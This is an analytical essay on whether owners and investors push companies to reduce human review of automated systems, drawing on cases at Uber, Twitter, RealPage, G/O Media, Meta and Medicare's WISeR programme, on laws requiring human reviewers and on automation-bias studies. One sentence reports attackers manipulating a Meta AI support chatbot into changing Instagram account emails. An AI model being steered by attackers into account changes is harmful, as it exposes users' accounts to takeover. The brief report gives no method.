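Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads with two employees in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop in the passenger seat to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes the change in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

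Uber told the investigators that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the driver, and that using one operator per car instead of two let it put more test cars on the road. A shift of 20 operators could run 20 cars rather than ten for the same wages. Uber was still a private company with no buyout debt, and venture funds were among its main backers. Its explanation fits the prediction that such companies cut review when it limits their growth, even if they aren't trying to reduce the wage bill.

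On 18 March 2018, about five months later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

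Uber had removed other protections too. It disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When braking could no longer prevent a crash, Uber's own software didn't brake hard and relied on the operator instead. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained nine, so it had good reason to know that operators' attention wandered.

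The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection, but not that a second operator would have saved Herzberg. A colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch a video, but might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road. Better software might also have saved her. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from six months later braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

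In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to blaming Vasquez because anyone's attention would fade on a test route that the car had already completed 72 times without trouble. If so, a second operator might have become bored too. But Green's argument also makes it harder to defend relying on one person as the last safeguard.

Vasquez told investigators that the move to one operator "corresponded with the change in Uber CEOs", according to techyes (2019). A new chief executive had started a few weeks earlier. But an operator might not know why managers made the decision, and her account doesn't show that investors asked for it.

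Uber said it regretted Herzberg's death and would "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It acknowledged that it had no formal safety plan but argued that its policies and engineering practices amounted to one. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away. Uber was still a private, venture-backed company when it restored the second operator.

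### Twitter: fewer safety engineers

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in October 2022. Loans that the company had to repay covered about $13 billion, or about 30% of the price, less than half the share in a typical buyout. But the interest was roughly $1 billion a year, a heavy burden for a company that had lost money in 2021 on revenue of about $5 billion. Unlike a private equity fund, Musk had no deadline for selling, so it is easier than in most buyouts to distinguish the effects of debt from those of a short time horizon.

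Twitter's moderators judge posts that users report or software flags, and its safety engineers build and maintain the software. Australia's online safety regulator used its legal powers to make the company say how many of each it had. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarises the answers, and Value the Markets' *X Corp. has slashed 30% of trust and safety staff* gives many of the underlying numbers:

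| Trust and safety staff worldwide | Just before the purchase | End of May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on the payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The 52% cut that attracted attention affected few people, because contractors did nearly all the moderating. The total number of moderators fell by only 13%. The cut was much deeper among the engineers who keep the automated tools working. As with the nursing homes, anyone counting only reviewers would have missed most of the cuts.

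Twitter reported that its median response to complaints about hateful tweets became 20% slower, and its response to complaints about direct messages 75% slower. The slowdown for direct messages is more worrying because Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful ones.

Fewer staff may not be the only reason for the delays. Twitter also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, a figure that apparently covers only Australian ones, and gave them no extra scrutiny. Users were reporting more hate speech, according to JURIST's *Australia internet watchdog reports safety layoffs at X corp*. Each moderator therefore probably had more reports to review even before the layoffs.

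JURIST attributes the cuts to Musk's efforts to reduce costs, which the debt had made more urgent. But Musk also wanted looser rules on speech and might have cut moderation even without the debt. Safety engineers don't seem to have been singled out. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the workforce had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a fall of roughly 80%, the same as for the safety engineers.

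The reductions continued after the first year. In May 2024 the European Commission compared the transparency reports that X must publish under EU law and found that X had almost 20% fewer moderators in March 2024 than in October 2023. The number of EU languages they covered had fallen from 11 to seven. These cuts are consistent with continued pressure from interest payments, though X had also lost a lot of advertising.

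X told the Australian regulator that it had no team dedicated to hateful conduct but that broader teams worked on it. The regulator found that, at the deadline, several of X's answers were wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, and it formally recorded that X had failed to comply. NDTV points out that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, used to work at Twitter, but the staff numbers came from the company.

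### RealPage: making it harder to disagree

RealPage sells software that recommends rents for apartments. The landlords who use it are the deployers, and their property managers are the human reviewers. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought RealPage, then a listed company, in April 2021 for about $10.2 billion, including debt. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued, alleging that RealPage helped competing landlords keep rents high (Bloomberg Government, *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*, 2024).

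According to the amended complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a property manager could each morning accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's or choose another. Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a written business reason for each. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reasons. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. One client complained that it was "almost like we [RealPage] made it hard to do anything but" accept.

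Landlords could also have the software accept its recommendations automatically. By default, this auto-accept function allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. A $2,000 rent could change by as much as $60 in a day or $160 in a week without anyone's approval. Landlords could change the limits or switch the function off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn the function on with limits of 0%, so that it approved no changes. The advisers then only had to persuade the client to raise the limits.

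RealPage didn't save on labour by doing this, since it paid advisers to look at overrides. The routine resembles the contractor's penalties for nurses who reversed the software, although here the penalty was extra work and an awkward conversation with the boss. Involving more people in each disputed rent made the property manager's judgement less likely to prevail.

Property managers still often disagreed with the software. Between January 2017 and June 2023, the final rent was within 1% of the recommendation 40% to 50% of the time. But more than 85% of rents were within 5%, and the department argues that the narrower measure understates the software's influence. Both interpretations are possible, because a manager who changes a recommended $2,000 to $1,950 has exercised some judgement but may never have considered whether the rent should be $1,800.

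Thoma Bravo's buyout can't explain why auto-accept existed, because landlords were using it more than three years earlier. In January 2018 an executive at the landlord Willow Bridge asked a counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how Greystar used it, and received Greystar's daily and weekly limits in reply. The new owner may have pushed the function harder, since the training material about widening the limits concerns AIRM, the newer of RealPage's two main products. But the department doesn't date that material in the passage where it quotes it. Comparing acceptance rates before and after April 2021 would be a better test, because a six-year average can't show whether property managers accepted recommendations more often under the new owner.

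The landlords also had different kinds of owner. Camden and Cushman & Wakefield are listed companies, while Blackstone owns LivCor. All of them stood to gain from higher rents, and tenants paid, which fits the broader explanation from the buyout research.

RealPage called the lawsuit "devoid of merit" and its technology pro-competitive, according to Fortune (2024). It has also noted that landlords are free to reject its prices, PBS reported. A more innocent explanation for questioning overrides is that a second opinion could stop a manager who panics in a slow week from cutting the rent, which may lose the landlord money.

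RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, so no trial tested these claims. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement bars RealPage from requiring landlords to accept its recommended prices, and landlords must be able to let recommendations fall as freely as they rise. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance, according to the Department of Justice.

### G/O Media: articles that no editor had read

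In April 2019 the private equity firm Great Hill Partners bought a group of websites that included the technology site Gizmodo and the satirical site The Onion, and named the group G/O Media. As a private company, it didn't publish its debts. In July 2023 G/O Media began publishing AI-written articles under bylines such as "Gizmodo Bot".

One was meant to list *Star Wars* films and series in chronological order. The Washington Post reported that James Whitbrook, a deputy editor who handled science fiction at Gizmodo, learned of the article roughly ten minutes before it appeared and hadn't seen it. An editor would normally have read such an article before publication. Whitbrook then sent the editor in chief 18 corrections and other comments, including that the list wasn't in chronological order.

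G/O Media's editorial director, Merrill Brown, told staff that a company with several technology sites should experiment with AI early. A spokesman called the trial a success and said the company didn't plan to cut editorial staff because of AI. Ars Technica reported that within two months, the company dismissed the staff of Gizmodo's Spanish edition and replaced their work with automatic translation. Some of the translated articles switched to English partway through.

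It is hard to see how a planned sale would have made this decision attractive, although the timing fits a fund preparing to sell. Great Hill was in its fifth year as owner, and G/O Media sold Gizmodo in June 2024 and most of its other sites in 2024 and 2025. The earlier theory of short horizons applies only to errors that surface after the sale, and readers found these within hours. An owner who wanted to impress buyers with cheap, automated articles would also have wanted those articles to be good.

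Publishers with other kinds of owners made similar mistakes at about the same time. Gannett, a publicly traded but heavily indebted newspaper company, paused its automated reports on school sports in August 2023 after readers mocked them. Weak advertising revenue and excitement about a new technology could explain both cases. Research on newspaper buyouts found that private equity owners cut editors, so the fund's influence is plausible, but the G/O Media case adds little evidence for it.

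### Meta: a founder who doesn't need investors' votes

Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that assess whether new features could violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Shareholders can't remove Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company has no buyout debt, so it should face less pressure from investors than most companies do. Its plan therefore suggests that such pressure isn't the main reason companies cut review.

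Previously, a feature couldn't go to users until risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, the team that builds the feature fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they do so if a project involves new risks or the team asks them to.

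This gives the decision to people with a reason to hurry. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that they will put speed ahead of looking for risks, because speed is easier to measure than the risks they miss.

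Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about youth risk and AI safety. Audits could make up for some of the lost human review if Meta reads enough cases carefully and acts on what it finds.

Under the plan, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data in the European Union. Allyn and Bond connect this exception with stricter EU rules. Zuckerberg controls the company in Europe too, so the founder's control can't explain the difference.

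Staff cuts followed in October 2025, when Meta reportedly dismissed more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo to staff that gave automation as the reason "we don’t need as many roles". A spokesman said the restructuring would help Meta "innovate faster while maintaining high compliance standards", according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

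Meta then extended automation to moderating posts and advertisements. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year while Zuckerberg spends heavily on developing AI, so reviewers' wages and data centres draw on the same budget.

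Zuckerberg also considered a much larger reorganisation. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes scenarios in which many teams would have shrunk by as much as 60%, with AI agents doing much of the work, supervised by fewer people. Meta dismissed 10% of its employees in May 2026 but called off planning for a second round in November. By then employees were in open revolt, the agents hadn't delivered the expected productivity, and some investors were asking what the spending on AI had achieved. Meta's staff seem to have restrained Zuckerberg at least as much as its investors did.

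How much harm all this caused is less clear. According to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), which summarises further findings by Reuters, major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them rose by 70%. But changes to Meta's code rose by 220% in a year. If the figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per new or updated feature hardly changed, because the number of features that reached users rose by only 36%. For users, the total number of incidents matters most, and incidents per feature matter more than incidents per code change.

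Two security failures in 2026 drew attention to Meta's controls. Attackers got an AI support chatbot to change the email addresses on Instagram accounts, which let them reset the passwords. The breach affected about 34,000 accounts, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), and Meta blamed the checks around the chatbot rather than the AI model. Meta paused one password-recovery experiment but left its other AI support tools running, according to The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). Meta also exposed employees' private conversations and performance data inside the company, and staff asked why its privacy reviews hadn't prevented this, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

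Neither failure is known to have resulted from an automated risk review approving something a human reviewer would have rejected. Human reviewers also missed serious problems at Meta before 2025. To show that automation made reviews worse, experts would have to judge which risks each process missed in a set of old and new projects, without knowing the projects' dates.

The evidence on moderation is slightly better, though Meta and its employees disagree. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained in November 2026 that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and that the AI misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English. It also reports Meta's answer that, in the company's tests, its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content, and found 10% more violations.

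Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the AI gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages. If 90% of posts are in English, the AI's overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of other languages face 50% more mistakes than before. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing its results by language.

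### How the five cases compare

| Company | Owner and debt | What changed | Reason given | Explanation other than the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Venture-backed; no buyout debt | One operator in each test car rather than two | A simpler tablet and more test cars | Managers underestimated how quickly attention fades |
| Twitter, 2022–23 | Musk; about $13 billion of buyout debt | 80% fewer safety engineers, 13% fewer moderators | Lower costs | Musk wanted looser rules and a smaller company |
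| RealPage | Listed, then Thoma Bravo from 2021 | Automatic acceptance; extra work for those who overrode | Higher revenue for landlords | Auto-accept existed by January 2018 |
| G/O Media, 2023 | Great Hill Partners; debt not public | AI articles without normal editing | Early experiments with AI | Publishers with other owners did the same |
| Meta, from 2025 | Founder control; no buyout debt | AI decides most product risk reviews | Faster decisions, with experts free for hard cases | AI may be good enough for routine cases |

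Meta is the most useful of these cases for judging how investors affect oversight. Its cuts were at least as broad as those at the two companies owned by private equity, so protection from shareholders doesn't guarantee careful review. Such protection may still matter, since a Meta controlled by shareholders might have cut sooner or deeper, or might have spent less on AI and kept its reviewers. Meta's cuts are consistent with the research on founder control, which gave little reason to expect founders to use their freedom to protect people outside the company.

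Neither private equity case shows that the fund caused the change. RealPage had an important part of its system before the buyout, and nobody has published instructions from Great Hill about the AI articles. Debt seems a more plausible cause at Twitter, where it was large relative to what the company earned. But Musk's views also favored the change, and no outsider can separate the two influences.

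More of the five companies reduced human checks for speed than to save money. Uber wanted more cars on the road, and Meta wanted faster launches. A study based only on falling payrolls might miss companies like these.

### Why these cases became public

A company that cut human review without deaths, lawsuits or unhappy staff wouldn't be on this list. Herzberg's death led to a federal investigation. Australia's regulator could legally demand numbers from X, and American prosecutors could obtain RealPage's training materials. At G/O Media and Meta, employees talked to reporters.

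Types of owner cannot be compared by counting known cases, because cuts at some companies are more likely to become public than cuts at others. Suppose 500 companies owned by private equity and 500 listed companies cut their reviews in the same way. If reporters uncovered 1% of the cases at the private equity companies, which publish less, and 4% at the listed ones, the public would hear about five cases and 20. Listed companies would seem four times as likely to cut review, even though they were not. The bias could also make private equity look worse, since campaigners and politicians watch it closely.

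The cases also don't show how dangerous it is to cut review. If one cut in 50 ends in a visible failure and only failures make the news, every known case will be a failure, even though 98% of cuts go unnoticed. Some of those unnoticed cuts may be harmless, while others may do harm that nobody traces back to them. Successful cuts become public mainly when a company advertises them, as Anthropic did with its programmers' code reviews.

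The evidence also varies in quality. The NTSB had access to Uber's data and staff and doesn't assign legal blame, so its account is the most reliable of the five. X supplied its own staff numbers because the law required it to. The Justice Department selected RealPage's most damaging documents to win a lawsuit. Much of what we know about G/O Media and Meta comes from employees who opposed the changes. Some of them were defending their own jobs, though they also knew the work better than anyone else.

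A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Meta's case refutes the idea that only owners with short horizons cut review, and Uber's shows that a company can cut it without buyout debt. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to choose companies before knowing whether they had cut review. They could build on the questions Australia's regulator put to X. It asked how many staff X had in each role just before the purchase and seven months after it, and eventually got the numbers. If the regulator sent the same questions to 100 companies that had changed owners and 100 similar ones that hadn't, it would have the data for a difference-in-differences study of human review.

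## Laws that require a human reviewer, and whether the reviewer helps

When Meta automated its risk reviews, it planned to have people keep making the decisions about products in the European Union, apparently because EU rules are stricter. A law requiring human review applies to every deployer, regardless of who owns it or how soon the owner plans to sell. But it is much harder for lawmakers to make reviewers pay attention than to require companies to have them.

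| Law | Who must review | When | With what authority | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer appoints, with competence and training | While the system is in use | They can override the output or stop the system | Logs, inspections, incident reports |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Someone at the organisation that decides | When the person affected asks | They can change the decision | Complaints, requests for information, lawsuits |
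| US Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Before a refusal on medical grounds | They make the decision | Government audits, appeals |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before a refusal, delay or change on medical grounds | They make the decision | State inspections, complaints |

### European rules

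Most deployers don't yet have to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include recruitment, credit scoring and health insurance pricing. They apply from 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A fund that sells a deployer before the end of 2027 may never have to comply, although the buyer will.

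Article 14 mainly binds developers, who must build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse its output and stop it. Article 26 binds deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and "necessary support" to do it. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how much. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

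Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they don't. The logs should help investigators reconstruct what the system did, but they won't necessarily show how long anyone looked at its output.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

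The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

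The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, whatever else is in their files, that looks like strong reliance, so override rates could become evidence in such cases. But somebody has to bring the case, and a rejected applicant rarely knows whether a person read the application. Most of the recruiters the UK's ICO examined believed their own managers were making the decisions.

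### American rules on refusing care

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. Before refusing care on medical grounds, the insurer must have a physician or other suitable professional review the case.

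UnitedHealth maintains that naviHealth's physicians do this, and the Lokken lawsuit may show whether they do. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, two senators say that all three large insurers insisted people made the final refusals, but that Senate staff had found signs of pressure to follow the machine. The senators also asked UnitedHealthcare how many of its reviewers are doctors. Insurers don't have to report that number, though they should.

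CMS proposed further "guardrails" for AI in November 2024 (CMS (2024)). It left them out of the final rule and deferred the question, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS tables GLP-1, AI prior auth policies in Medicare Advantage final rule*.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's software may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and state officials may inspect it. Several other states have similar laws in force:

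- Texas forbids an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and lets the insurance commissioner audit such systems at any time.
- Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Maryland requires insurers to review how their AI tools perform at least once a quarter.

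State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay for their staff's care themselves. They also set few requirements for how carefully the professional must review a case. The hypothetical prior-authorization contractor could cut its nurses' review in four ways. SB 1120 would stop it from removing the reviewer or reviewing only a sample of refusals, but it could still shorten each check or penalise nurses who disagree with the software.

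### WISeR: a clinician between the vendor and its payment

Medicare's WISeR programme (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is close to an experiment on this problem. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last six years. Doctors treating patients in traditional Medicare there must either seek approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company handles the requests in each state and earns money from refusals, but a clinician must confirm each refusal.

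Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for what their reviews cost, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) explains. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. WISeR's vendors instead get a share of the spending they avert. The formula in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) is:

payment per refusal = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

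The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the service that the state's contractors were already refusing on medical grounds in 2025. It is applied so that vendors aren't paid for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the vendor's score.

Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%. For each refusal that stands, a vendor with a top score earns $900 and one with the lowest score earns $810. Neither earns anything for an approval. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes, the required review costs $50. As with naviHealth, a refusal earns the vendor far more than the review costs.

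CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards besides the clinician's review. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The vendor gets at most one payment per patient for a service, bears the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if it later approves the request or the claim succeeds on appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a vendor.

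These safeguards should deter a vendor from refusing everything, but they are weaker against refusals in doubtful cases. If every refused request comes back once and costs another $50 to review, a vendor that earns $900 per refusal still profits from refusing unless it reverses about 94% of its refusals. The vendor also rules on the resubmission, and gives up its payment if it approves. To reach an independent judge, the doctor must usually treat the patient without approval, have the claim refused and then appeal (DLA Piper (2026)), which many doctors won't risk on an expensive procedure.

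The quality score doesn't change the incentive much. A vendor whose multiplier drops from 100% to 90% can recover the loss by making 11% more refusals that aren't overturned. The threat of expulsion is probably more effective, if CMS is willing to carry it out and has another vendor to replace the one it expels.

Medicare has paid reviewers from savings before. According to DLA Piper, those contingency-fee audits led to denials and a large backlog of appeals.

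### WISeR's first year

CMS had released no comprehensive data by June 2026, when Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter asking for each state's figures on waiting times, refusals and appeals. Most of what is known comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In the records EFF obtained, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the vendor for Washington state, refused more than it approved.

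In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and 84% after review by physicians at the vendor, Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, the physicians approved 22 of every 38 that hadn't passed at first, or 58%, which suggests they weren't simply rubber-stamping refusals. The 58% isn't an override rate, though, because the software may have passed those cases to physicians without recommending a refusal, and some requesting doctors may have supplied missing records in the meantime.

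The final refusal rate in Texas, 16%, was about twice that of Medicare Advantage in 2024. CMS chose services it considers prone to waste, so we would expect a higher rate even from perfect reviewers.

Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request until it was. Another vendor, under the same payment formula and the same rule about clinicians, refused more than half. The states and the mix of services differ, but the legal requirement left each vendor a lot of discretion. Cohere Health and Innovaccer are both backed by venture capital, but six vendors in six states are too few to show whether ownership made a difference.

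CMS did supervise its six vendors. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that it sent warning letters to four of them between January and March. CMS told Virtix that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days when the limit was three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

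Delay seems to be the best-documented harm so far. Sixteen hospitals in Washington state said in April that getting approval took four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Nobody has published how long the clinicians spend on a refusal or how often they reject the software's advice. CMS's guide sets a deadline for decisions but no minimum time for the review.

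Congress may end WISeR before better data arrive. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal, but the temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some ban decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. They tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice.

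If that is right, the policies may do harm. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who signs off on it, and that person can take the blame when the system fails. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works in practice. A rule that demands only a signature is attractive to a company whose owner wants to cut costs, because a signature costs little.

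Experiments support much of his argument. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did much worse after wrong suggestions, with accuracy falling from 82% to 46%. Still, experience helped a great deal, which is a reason to worry when a new owner replaces senior reviewers.

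Training may not be enough to make reviewers catch an AI's errors. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose suggestions were all correct. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were more than 20 percentage points lower.

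*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but did seem to make it more severe, because participants under pressure moved further towards the AI's wrong answers. In an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Rosbach and colleagues report that 28 trained experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, bad advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct answer. Overall they did better with the AI than without it, and its help also seemed to offset some of the damage from hurrying.

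This makes the contractor's two-minute checks less alarming than they might have seemed, but the two tasks are only loosely similar. Judging an image takes seconds, while a nurse with two minutes may never reach the page of the medical record that contradicts the software.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. RealPage required property managers to write a reason for each rent they rejected, so the extra work probably reduced disagreement even among managers whom nobody pressured. Laws that require written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the machine would create the same problem.

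Many of these experiments use people with nothing at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the evidence of bias was also much weaker in the other studies that did this.

Evidence from a real workplace is also encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show them some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they couldn't see the correct one and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had also spoken to the callers or read the case histories,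 which gave them much more information for questioning a score than a reviewer would have from the software's summary alone.

### When reviewers make decisions worse

Even an attentive reviewer can do harm by overruling a machine that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as a reviewer does. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

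The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so an average reviewer would probably reduce accuracy on more tasks now.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined pretrial release decisions in an American court system that gives judges an algorithm's recommendation. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In that court, a law letting every judge override the algorithm would have made most decisions worse, but banning overrides would have wasted the skill of the best judges.

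Similarly, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that at 15 companies that used a job test to rank applicants, managers who more often hired against the ranking ended up with workers who left sooner.

These results don't settle whether review is worthwhile when one kind of error is worse than the other. The American health rules require a person only for refusals, so the reviewer can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse. Suppose software refuses 100 requests, 20 of them wrongly. A nurse corrects 12 of those 20, but also approves 16 requests that the software was right to refuse. Correct decisions fall from 80 to 76, so the review did harm if judged by accuracy alone. Yet the number of patients wrongly refused falls from 20 to eight. Leaving aside its cost, the review is worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than a third worse than a wrongful approval.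 Most people would probably say it is for stroke rehabilitation, but they might not for a useless injection.

People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as the chance to explain an unusual situation to someone who can act on it.

### What a rule would have to specify

To ensure real review, a law has to regulate reviewers' time, skill and willingness to disagree, all of which owners can easily reduce. A minimum review time is the easiest of these requirements to write. A rule could limit the contractor's nurses to 80 files in an eight-hour day, which gives them an average of six minutes per file and lets them spend less time on simple ones. This would stop the owner from saving money by doubling the caseload, but a nurse could still spend six minutes on a file without thinking about it.

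Override rates are harder to interpret. Let e be the share of the software's refusals that are wrong, s the share of wrong refusals that the nurses reverse, and f the share of correct refusals that they reverse by mistake. The override rate o is then

o = e × s + (1 − e) × f
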